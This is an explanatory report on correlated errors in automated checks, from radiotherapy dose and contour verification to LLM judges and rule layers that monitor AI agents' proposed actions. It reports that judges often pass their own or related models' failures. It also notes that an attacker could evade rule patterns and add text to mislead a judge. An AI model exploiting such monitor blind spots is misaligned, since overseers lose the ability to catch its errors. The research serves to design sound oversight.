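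Hoffmann traced the difference between the two Monte Carlo versions to one of the three generic beam models. Generic data keep the check independent, so they can expose a mistake in the clinic's own measurements, but they may describe its machine badly. Customising the data improves the fit but can introduce the clinic's mistake into the check. Hoffmann recommends validating generic models thoroughly before use, which a clinic could do with measurements that it did not use to set up the planning system.

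Researchers have also extended recalculation to proton therapy. In *Towards implementation of independent calculation-based dose verification in proton therapy* (2025), the calculated dose at single points differed from measurements by 0.7% on average, and more than 95% of points in clinical plans passed the comparison with tolerances of 3% and 3 mm. This suggests that the check would raise few false alarms. The study did not test faulty plans, so it doesn't show how often the check would miss an error.

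### A neural network that checks another program's contours

A radiotherapy plan with wrong contours can protect the wrong part of the neck even if the dose calculation is correct. MD Anderson uses a program to draw contours for nearly all its head and neck patients. The program takes a set of earlier scans with known contours, called an atlas, and fits them to the new patient. A separate study of automatic head and neck contouring found that it saved 180 minutes per patient but still left 66 minutes of corrections. *Automatic detection of contouring errors using convolutional neural networks* (Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues, 2019) describes a second program, built to find the contours that needed attention.

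The checking network draws its own contours of 16 structures, such as the eyes, the spinal cord and the jaw, without access to the atlas program's contours. A simple comparison, like the bank's comparison of two readings of an invoice, then flags any structure whose two contours differ too much. An earlier checker at MD Anderson assessed the atlas program's contours by their features and was right only 63% of the time. Many wrong contours had a plausible shape but were a few millimetres or centimetres out of place.

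The measure of agreement is the Dice coefficient:

**Dice = 2 × shared volume / (volume of first contour + volume of second contour)**

The Dice coefficient is 1 if the two contours coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The same displacement lowers Dice more for a small organ. If the contour of a box-shaped organ is shifted 2 mm along its width, Dice falls to 0.75 for an organ 8 mm wide but only to 0.99 for one 150 mm wide. Rhee and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each type of organ.

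An experienced radiation oncologist graded the atlas program's contours for 60 patients as acceptable, needing minor editing or needing major editing. The researchers used 40 patients to choose thresholds at which no major error passed, then tested the thresholds on the other 20. The check caught 99% of major errors and raised false alarms on 19% of the other contours, averaged over all the organs except the optic chiasm, where the two optic nerves cross.

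These were the atlas program's own errors, so the study measured the conditional miss rate directly. The 99% is uncertain, however, because there were only about 50 major errors among the test patients. The check missed one, on an optic nerve. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%, and perhaps higher, because several errors may come from the same unusual patient.

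The system raised an average of about two false alarms per patient. Nearly half of its alarms were false, even though almost a fifth of the contours had major errors.

Minor errors were much harder to detect. When the researchers set the thresholds to catch these as well, the check missed 20% of the faulty contours and flagged about 40% of the good ones. A minor error can be no larger than the normal disagreement between the network and a physician. For example, one jaw contour with a minor error passed with a Dice coefficient of 0.867, but the network's jaw contours averaged only 0.868 when compared with those drawn by physicians.

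The check caught all three major errors in the optic chiasm contours but also flagged 13 of the other 14. A monitor that repeats a task has to be reasonably good at it, but the chiasm is hard to see on a CT scan, and the network's own contours matched the physicians' with a Dice coefficient of only 0.41.

### How independent the two contouring programs are

The two programs' different methods probably explain much of the result. Most of the atlas program's major errors occurred with patients who lay in an irregular position or had abnormally large tumours. The program has to stretch a limited set of earlier scans to fit such patients, whereas the network learned from the clinical contours of 3,495 people. In terms of Littlewood and Miller's model, inputs that were hard for one method seem to have been easier for the other.

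But both programs learned from MD Anderson's doctors. The network was trained on contours from 2004 to 2018, and the hospital had used the atlas program clinically for part of that time. Some of the training contours may therefore have been atlas output that a doctor corrected. If doctors habitually left a certain small error uncorrected, the network could have learned it. Rhee and colleagues removed training contours that differed greatly from those of a partly trained network, but this would not have removed an error that doctors consistently left in.

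The cochlea, in the inner ear, is a harmless example of a shared convention. MD Anderson's doctors include the semicircular canals in its contour to reduce the risk of hearing loss, while doctors working with the AI company DeepMind left them out. The network's cochlea contours were three to four times as large as those from DeepMind's model, and its Dice coefficient fell from about 0.66 against MD Anderson's contours to about 0.41 against those of DeepMind's doctors. A hospital that uses the narrower definition would get false alarms from this monitor. At MD Anderson, the check alone would not reveal that the center's own definition was unusual.

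The difference in method may also be disappearing. *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring* describes a hospital in Groningen that has used a neural network to draw the contours since 2019. If such a hospital adds a second network as a monitor, both networks may have trouble with the same scans. The MD Anderson result doesn't show how often this would happen, because only the monitor there was a neural network.

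*Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours* (Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mayo Clinic system that checks contours without needing a second contour for comparison. The system learned what each organ normally looks like from 490 accurate sets of contours, and it flags outliers. However, it could miss a normal-looking contour in slightly the wrong place, a problem Rhee and colleagues found with earlier methods of this kind.

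### Errors in the scan and the prescription

If a technician files another patient's scan under the name of the patient awaiting treatment, the two contouring programs can still outline the same organs and the two dose programs can still calculate matching doses, so neither comparison reveals the error. *Independent calculation of dose from a helical TomoTherapy unit* lists the wrong scan among the errors that a measurement on a phantom also misses, because the measurement tests the plan without the patient.

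A wrong prescription gets through in the same way. If the doctor intended 60 grays but somebody entered 70, every program works as designed but uses 70 as the target.

| Error | Second dose calculation | Measurement before treatment | Second contouring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong beam data in the planning system | Can detect it if it has its own data | Can detect it if the limits are strict | Cannot detect it |
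| Plan damaged on the way to the machine | Cannot detect it | Can detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Healthy organ outlined in the wrong place | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Can detect it |
| Another patient's scan | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Wrong prescription | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |

Adding more programs that read the same file would not change the last two rows. Measuring the radiation that passes through the patient during the first session can help catch a wrong scan, because the measurement won't match the prediction. Sun Nuclear, which sells equipment for this purpose, cites a review of 343 serious errors and near misses in which adding such a measurement raised the share that checks could detect from 6% to 80%. By then the patient has received one session's dose, but in a 30-session treatment the other 29 can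 still be corrected. The measurement would not reveal a wrong prescription, because the machine delivers exactly what the plan specifies.

A doctor who knows the patient can catch both errors, since they may remember that the tumour was on the left or see that 70 grays doesn't fit the diagnosis. This knowledge comes from outside the plan's files, and it is the main thing human review adds. It is less clear that people are good at finding misplaced outlines in dozens of images. Brooks and colleagues call manual review of contours time-consuming and error-prone, and Rhee and colleagues warn that it can be biased.

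If doctors looked only at flagged contours, a hospital could save time, but nobody would see the errors that the monitor missed. In Groningen, a technologist checks every contour and adjusts it where necessary before planning begins. If a hospital with a contour monitor kept that rule, the technologist could use the flags to decide where to look hardest. It would also be sensible for the doctor to confirm the scan and the prescription separately, before a long series of correct-looking outlines makes the whole plan seem right.

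All these programs do narrow jobs, and their outputs can be compared with something measurable. A detector in a phantom measures the dose in grays. The right contour is less certain, since another oncologist might have graded some of Rhee's 60 patients differently, but software can at least calculate how much two contours overlap. An AI agent's free text, such as a summary of a patient's history, can't be measured this way. The hospital could still have a second program extract the medicines and doses from the patient's record and compare them with those in the summary. A doctor or an LLM judge would have to check the rest.

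## Language models that make the same mistakes

The contour check at MD Anderson worked well partly because its two programs used different methods. An LLM judge that checks an AI agent usually lacks this advantage, because the agent runs on a language model too. Researchers have found that such models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance, even when different companies built the models. A bank can reduce the problem by choosing a monitor from another model family, but only if that monitor is good enough at the task.

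### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, using only questions that both got wrong. They took the answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. A leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

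A question with four options has three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Extra options reduced the agreement, but by a much smaller proportion than they reduced chance agreement. An invoice amount has thousands of possible wrong values, so two misreadings would almost never match by chance. They can still match often if both models take the total from the same wrong line.

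Random guessing is a weak baseline for measuring agreement between models because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This explains part of the agreement, but the agreement can still do harm, since invoices also contain tempting wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key are a bigger concern. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer appear to share an error, and the best models would do this most often.

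The researchers then estimated what makes two models more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, but accuracy mattered more. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rate was about 13.5 points higher than that of an average pair. This held after controlling for a shared company, so a bank that buys the two best models from different vendors may get less diversity than it expects.

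In a third test, 20 models scored how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and people scored a quarter of the 1,800 combinations. The newest models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, were from late 2024. The differences between a model's scores and the human scores correlated at about 0.65 from one model to another. Some of this correlation may come from the human raters, because if a rater is unusually harsh on one résumé, every model appears to have overrated it.

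Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but when one model underrates an applicant, another is much less likely to rate that applicant fairly than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

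### How a judge overstates a weaker model

An LLM judge without an answer key in effect grades against its own answer, so it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues tested judges this way and found that they generally overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

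Suppose a judge model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and assesses two other models. Suppose also that when the judge and either model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, the rate observed on HELM.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 900 |
| Both model and judge correct | 540 | 760 |
| Both wrong | 140 | 60 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 84 | 36 |
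| Answers the judge marks as correct | 624 | 796 |
| Share of the model's errors that the judge passes | 21% | 36% |

The judge rejects 60 of the weaker model's correct answers but accepts 84 of its wrong ones, so it reports an accuracy of 62.4% instead of 60%. If the wrong answers had matched only by chance, it would have accepted about 47 of them and reported 58.7%.

The judge gives the stronger model a score of 79.6% instead of 90% because it rejects 140 correct answers. A bank might conclude from the low score that the judge is strict with this model, but the judge also passes 36% of the model's errors, a higher share than for the weaker model. A judge can therefore score an agent too low on average and still miss a large share of its mistakes.

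### CAPA and the preference for similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models are after allowing for their accuracy. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

**CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. CAPA is 0 if the models agree exactly that often and 1 if they always agree with certainty. It is negative if they agree less often than independent models would.

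Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They would choose the same wrong answer on a third of those, so the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If both are actually right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12, with the same wrong answer on 6 of those, the observed agreement is 0.78, and CAPA is (0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.37.

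If all 12 pairs of wrong answers had differed, CAPA would have been 0.19. An older measure, error consistency, depends only on whether each model was right or wrong, so it is 0.5 whether 6 of the pairs match or none do. A bank that compared the two models' answers, as in the invoice example, would miss 6 of the first model's 20 errors in the first case and none in the second. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers count as nearly alike.

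Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour similar models. They put 8,707 difficult questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice to measure accuracy and similarity, and once as open questions. Nine judges, mostly 2024 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, marked the open responses without an answer key.

The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. Across the nine judges, the average correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it scored was 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, because strong judges are similar to other strong models, which get high scores for answering more questions correctly. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65,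 but it remained statistically significant for every judge.

The same paper sorted 130 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models with further training to follow instructions, the kind a bank would normally use. The results show only an association between accuracy and similar mistakes. They also cover only multiple-choice tests, so they don't establish how similar two models' errors would be in a long free-text summary.

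### Judges of their own programs

A firm may save money by using the same model as both agent and monitor. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how this affects the miss rate, using 12 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the clearest experiment, each model wrote programs for 177 problems. The same models then judged, for each of 5,685 tests, whether a program would pass. Running the program gave the correct answer, so grading the judges did not depend on opinion. The table shows how often five of the judges said a program would pass a test that it failed.

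| Judge | Its own failures | Failures of unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 58% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6% | 8% |

A buyer who tested GPT-5 as a monitor only on other models' programs would find an excellent miss rate of 2%, but the rate was about 20 times as high on GPT-5's own programs. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass a failure by gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, as one by an unrelated model. Most other monitors were between 0.9 and 1.7 times as likely to pass a related model's failure as an unrelated model's.

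The difficulty of spotting GPT-5's mistakes explains some of the gap, but not all of it. GPT-5 failed only 337 tests, and a strong programmer's few remaining mistakes may be hard for anyone to spot. Pombal and colleagues confirmed that stronger models' failures were harder to judge. They then compared GPT-5's verdicts on tests that both it and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own failure as one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 12 times as likely as one by Qwen3 235B.

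A judge with a low ratio between the two columns can still be poor. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was only 1.3 because it missed most failures, no matter who wrote the program. Qwen3 235B missed few failures and showed no preference for itself, but only 65% of its verdicts were correct. Most of its mistakes must therefore have been false alarms, and the paper's totals imply that it rejected nearly half of the results that had passed.

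The effect also varies by task. When the judges checked simple instructions, such as a ban on commas, most ratios were close to 1. GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, but GPT-5 had only 32 failures of its own in that test, too few to rule out chance. More reasoning by the judge did not reduce the bias there.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with 48,562 grading criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. The smallest Gemma model scored its own nearly 11 points higher, while the Llama models did not favor their own answers. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference because they had no correct answers for this test. The preference was larger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, where a hospital would particularly want an impartial check.

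Part of the cause may be that models recognise their own work. On the programming test, nine judges with publicly available weights also had to guess which programs they had written. When they recognised a program as their own, they were 1.9 times as lenient towards it as towards unrelated programs, but they were not at all lenient towards their own programs that they failed to recognise. A simpler cause probably contributes as well. A model that wrote a faulty program because it misunderstood the problem may misunderstand the problem in the same way when it judges the program.

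### Panels of judges

Firms can also ask several models to vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

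Kohli, a researcher at Apple, converted the correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)**

With an average correlation of 0.391, the panel of nine judges was worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A bank would need verified answers to identify the best judge, but it needs them to measure the miss rate anyway.

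Instead of taking a majority vote, the bank could accept only unanimous verdicts and refer everything else to an employee. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, so 29 errors would get through, compared with 280 under majority voting. The employee would have to review the other 681 items, including 430 that the majority had judged correctly. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, so a panel reading ordinary invoices should disagree less often.

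Choosing judges from different model families helped surprisingly little. The average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the original nine judges provided.

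Some of this correlation comes from ambiguous sentences. Kohli measured each sentence's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it, and found that this explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. But a sentence that is easy for people can still be hard for language models, which would make it a shared difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. The judges were also worth only about two votes when choosing the better of two answers, a separate task in which the correct choice was fixed in advance.

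Groups of ten people, simulated from the same human answers, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. People share errors too, but apparently fewer than language models do. The comparison assumes the annotators are interchangeable, because Kohli had only their combined answers for each item.

A newer paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), found somewhat more independence. Its ten judges with publicly available weights were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. On one dataset, correlations were 0.19 higher between judges from the same family than between judges from different families, a much larger gap than Kohli's. Choosing a judge from another family therefore helps, though how much depends on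 the task and the models.

Panels also reduced self-preference in Pombal's programming test. GPT-5 judging alone was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. When five judges from different model families decided by majority vote, the ratio for GPT-5's programs was 4.2.

### What makes two models related

A company may build a product by further training another developer's base model, and the product can inherit that model's errors. Companies that train their models separately may still use much of the same text from the internet, including the same false statements.

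Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, is a less visible link between models. Developers usually do this to make a smaller and cheaper model that behaves similarly. The new model can learn the old one's mistakes as if they were correct answers, even if their architectures differ. Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers, can have a similar effect. If two developers use the same model to grade their training examples, both products may pick up its preferences. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work by Dawei Li and others in which judges favoured models trained on data the judges had generated.

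A buyer may not know any of this, because developers often keep the architecture and training data of commercial models secret. Kim and colleagues could not consistently obtain these details for the models on HELM. A software vendor may also sell a monitor under its own brand without naming the model inside, or replace that model later. Pombal and colleagues grouped models into families by developer, and they say that how best to measure relatedness is an open question.

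On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. The models could be closely related, or the leaderboard's records could be mixed up, but a bank that chose this pair for diversity would have had almost none.

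The bank can detect such a pair without learning the models' history by giving both models the same few hundred documents with known answers and comparing their mistakes.

### When a weaker outside monitor is worse

The usual advice is to take the monitor from another family. The beta factor from the earlier section helps to show when this works:

**conditional miss rate = s + (1 − s) × m**

Here, s is the beta factor, the share of the agent's errors that the monitor is certain to repeat, and m is the share of the remaining errors that the monitor misses.

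Suppose a strong monitor from the agent's own model family misses the 30% of the agent's errors that it shares, plus 5% of the rest. In total it misses 33.5% of the agent's errors, or 67 of the 200 in the bank's 10,000 payments. An outside monitor that shares only 10% of the agent's errors but misses 30% of the rest would miss 37%, or 74 errors. The outside monitor becomes the better choice once it misses less than about 26% of the errors it doesn't share. If it missed 10% of those, it would miss only 38 errors in total.

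Pombal's programming results suggest that good and bad outside monitors can differ this much in practice. Suppose the bank's agent runs on GPT-5 and the miss rates from that test apply to its 200 wrong payments.

| Monitor | Miss rate in the programming test | Wrong payments that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17%, on unrelated models' failures | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 38%, on its own failures | 76 |
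| Llama 4 Maverick | 58%, on unrelated models' failures | 116 |

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors GPT-5, fewer than half as many errors get through as when GPT-5 checks itself. With Llama 4 Maverick as the monitor, 50% more errors get through than when GPT-5 checks itself. A rule that required only a different vendor would accept either monitor, because neither comes from GPT-5's developer.

However, the three rates come from different sets of errors. The two outside monitors assessed the failures of many models, some of them weak, and GPT-5's failures were harder to judge than most, so their miss rates on GPT-5's failures would probably be higher than the table shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5's own failures were about as hard to judge as GPT-5's, and it missed 30% of them, even though it may have favored its own outputs. If it also missed 30% of GPT-5's failures, 59 wrong payments would get through,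 which is still fewer than 76. Llama 4 Maverick's disadvantage would probably grow.

The benefit of choosing a more accurate outside model is also limited, because accurate models tend to share more errors. If the bank switches to a more accurate monitor, m falls but s may rise. The bank can't determine from the published studies which effect would be larger for its own invoices, especially as most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

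The bank can compare the two candidate monitors by giving both the same 100 verified errors from its agent. Suppose the related monitor misses 38 errors and the outside monitor misses 25, including 17 that both miss. The related monitor then misses 21 errors that the outside one catches, and the reverse is true of 8. If the two were equally good at catching errors, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

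In the same test, using both monitors and holding a payment if either flagged it would have stopped all but the 17 incorrect payments that both missed. If the monitors' errors were independent, both would have missed only 9 or 10. The bank would also have to run both monitors on a sample of correct payments to measure false alarms, because each monitor adds its own.

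## Rules and language models checking the same agent actions

Since LLM judges share many errors, a bank may gain more by pairing a judge with a rule layer than with a second judge. Yang tested both pairings in an October 2026 preprint. A rule layer and a judge together missed about as few dangerous actions as they would if their errors were independent, while two judges missed nearly five times as many. But the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a field they were not written for, and the data are too limited to establish that the errors of rules and judges are independent.

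### The actions and the checks

The test contains 1,119 actions that an agent with access to tools might propose, such as deleting a production database or publishing a password. According to their labels, a monitor should block 560 of them, allow 379 and attach a warning to 180. Yang measured misses on the 560 actions that should be blocked and false alarms on the 379 that should be allowed.

The rule layer has 174 rules, each of which checks the action's text for a pattern. The four LLM judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. They read the action but not its human-written description, because many descriptions named the threat. When Yang showed the descriptions to an additional judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its misses in one collection fell from 7 of 87 to none. A bank could similarly overestimate a monitor's accuracy by testing it on case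 files that still contained the investigators' notes.

Yang's project wrote the actions for testing, partly with a language model, so the results are not conditional miss rates for any real agent.

### Joint misses and equivalent layers

The table compares two pairs of checks. It counts an action that a check referred to a person as caught.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses |
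|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Haiku missed 59 dangerous actions, and Opus missed 29 of those, or 49%. The rules missed 75, and Opus missed 7 of those, or 9%. Opus was therefore a poor check on Haiku and a good one on the rules, which can't be predicted from its overall miss rate of 10.5%.

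Yang converts these results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent checks, each with the pair's average miss rate, that would produce the same joint miss rate:

**equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate)**

The average is the geometric mean, which for two checks is the square root of the product of their miss rates. For Haiku and Opus it is 10.5%, so the pair counts as ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. For the rules and Opus it is 11.9%, so the pair counts as ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119), or about 2.1 layers. The second judge therefore added about a third of an independent check, and the rules added a whole one. The rules and Opus score slightly above 2 because they had 7 joint misses, where 8 would be expected if they were independent, and that difference could easily be chance.

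The measure is at its floor when the less accurate check catches nothing that the more accurate one misses. This floor is 1 if both checks have the same miss rate and rises as their rates diverge. Suppose a judge misses 5% of errors and a rule layer misses 50%, including all those the judge misses. The rules then add nothing, yet the formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.158), or about 1.6 layers. A vendor could present this as more than half an extra check. The floors for the two pairs in the table are 1.00 and 1.06, so this effect does not distort their results.

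Yang also reports φ, the correlation between two checks' misses. This is the ρ in the first section's formula for correlated failures, calculated from the observed counts. φ is 0.43 for Haiku and Opus and −0.02 for the rules and Opus. The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges and for none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge.

Choosing judges from different vendors gained little. Pairs of Anthropic judges were worth 1.2 to 1.3 layers, and pairs that included GPT-5.5 were worth 1.4 to 1.6. About half of this advantage disappeared when Yang counted referrals as misses, and the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection that didn't record the exact model version or settings. Pairing the DeepSeek judge, for which Yang kept full records, with any of the other four gave only 1.3 to 1.4 layers. This agrees with the correlated errors that Kim, Goel and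 their colleagues found on question sets.

### How far the result holds

The rules and Opus both missed only seven such actions, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang set a test for independence before calculating its result. To pass, a miss by one check should at most double or halve the odds of a miss by the other. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed. The rules and GPT-5.5 had only two joint misses, so the data were compatible with a miss by one making the odds of a miss by the other anywhere from a third as high to ten times as high.

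A looser test required only that φ be below 0.3. All four pairs passed, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, even though a miss by one raised the odds of a miss by the other more than eightfold. Yang therefore rejected the looser test and concluded only that the study had detected no correlation between the rules and the judges.

Independence is also of limited use if the rules are poor. The rules missed 52.9% of the cloud-system actions, so even if their errors were unrelated to the judge's, they would let through about half of what the judge missed. A rule layer with a judge missed significantly fewer actions than two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the collection that had helped to improve the rules, but did better in only one of 12 on the cloud collection.

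Another test used 558 risky commands from a different research team. The rules missed 77% of them, and the three judges missed between 60% and 73%. When the rules were paired with each judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Rules and judges can therefore miss the same actions, and a bank cannot assume that its cases will resemble the more favourable collections.

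The judges may miss some of the same actions because those actions are harder to judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang rated each action's difficulty by how many of the other checks missed it. These ratings could account for 54% to 62% of the excess in joint misses when they came from the other two judges, but only 32% to 48% when they also included the rule layer. The study cannot establish which range is closer to the truth, and the unexplained part does not prove that the judges share a particular weakness.

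No attacker adapted to the checks, either. A fraudster who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, then add text to mislead the judge. Such attacks could make joint misses far more common than 1.3%.

Yang is the preprint's sole author and also developed the rule layer and led the project behind the three main collections. The individual verdicts and analysis scripts are public, which makes the calculations easier to check. The preprint lists seven conclusions that Yang withdrew during the analysis, including that the rules and the judges were independent.

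### Accuracy alone and accuracy in combination

Yang's results give a buyer reason to distrust a monitor's score from a test of that monitor alone. If referrals count as misses, the rule layer missed 13.9% of dangerous actions, about the same as the four judges' average of 13.3%. But when Yang added either the rules or a fourth judge to groups of three judges, the rules caught an average of about 22 actions that the group had missed, while the fourth judge caught between 5 and 6. All four judges together failed to stop 19 actions, and adding the rules reduced this to two.

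Improving a monitor's score may also add nothing to the combined system. Yang added a set of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Combined with any three judges, however, the larger rule layer caught exactly the same actions as before, because all four judges already caught the cloud actions that the new rules caught. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own but caught two or three that each group of judges had missed. Yang's cloud rules were only one set of additional rules, and another set might have caught actions that the judges missed. A bank can check whether new rules would help by testing them on the errors that its existing monitors let through.

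The rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Both flagged the same six, so a bank that stopped every action flagged by either check would have stopped 28 harmless ones, or 11%.

The ranking of the judges depended on whether referrals to a person counted as catches or misses. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions and let 8 through. If referrals count as catches, it missed 1.4% and was easily the best judge. If they count as misses, it missed 9.8%, close to Opus at 10.9%. This was one of the five conclusions that reversed, and in all five, counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better. In another of the five, it made GPT-5.5's errors appear less correlated with those of the other judges.

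A bank's figure would probably lie between those extremes. If its employees stopped half of the 47 referred actions, GPT-5.5 and the employees together would miss about 5.6%. An evaluation should therefore report referrals separately, so the bank can combine them with measurements of how often its own employees stop referred actions.

The model being tested can change partway through a test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each reply. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection but 32% of those in the rule layer's own benchmark. Yang had planned to exclude batches from the less common version but kept them because excluding them would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions.

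A judge's errors can change greatly with the model version. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms. In a separate run, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76. In an older run, a model also recorded as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 and raised 6. The instructions and the way the judge received the cases differed between runs, so the version number alone doesn't fully identify what an evaluation measured. The contrast between pairing two judges and pairing rules with a judge held in all these runs, although individual miss rates changed. A bank should record the model name and settings for every verdict, in testing and in operation, and repeat the test when they change.

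### What a bank can certify without independence

The joint miss rate of several monitors cannot exceed the lowest individual miss rate. If one monitor misses 10% of the agent's 200 wrong payments and another misses 30%, at most 20 can get past both. Multiplying the rates would suggest only 6. The limit of 20 holds however closely the monitors' errors are related, provided that both rates are conditional miss rates for this agent, but it doesn't account for any wrong payments that only the second monitor catches.

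To claim more, the bank has to measure how often both monitors miss the same error, by running them on the same set of verified errors. If it tests a random sample of 300 errors and at least one monitor catches each of them, the bank can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 1%. If the agent is wrong on 2% of payments, the bank would have to verify about 15,000 payments to find 300 errors.

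Sometimes a firm has results for smaller groups of monitors but not for all of them together. Suppose three monitors each miss 20 of 200 wrong payments, and tests of each pair find 8 payments that both monitors miss. All three together can miss at most 8, because every pair also misses any payment that all three miss. Without the pair tests, the limit would be 20. If the firm assumed that the monitors' misses were independent, it would expect all three to miss only 0.2 payments on average.

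*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) develops this kind of calculation for groups of AI agents. A contract here is a set of written conditions that an agent's work must meet, such as a transaction limit or a refund policy. Fixed code, with no language model, checked whether each agent had met its contract.

Their main experiment shows that two agents' failures can be far from independent. Two copies of a model from the French company Mistral worked in sequence on 6,000 retail and financial tasks. One failed on 39% of the tasks and the other on 37%. If these failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on about 15% of the tasks, but both failed on 36%. Of the tasks on which at least one failed, both failed on 90%. The first agent may have passed some failures to the second in its output, but this overlap was still 83% when the agents worked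 separately.

Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between failures, but a Google model brought no consistent improvement over a different Mistral model.

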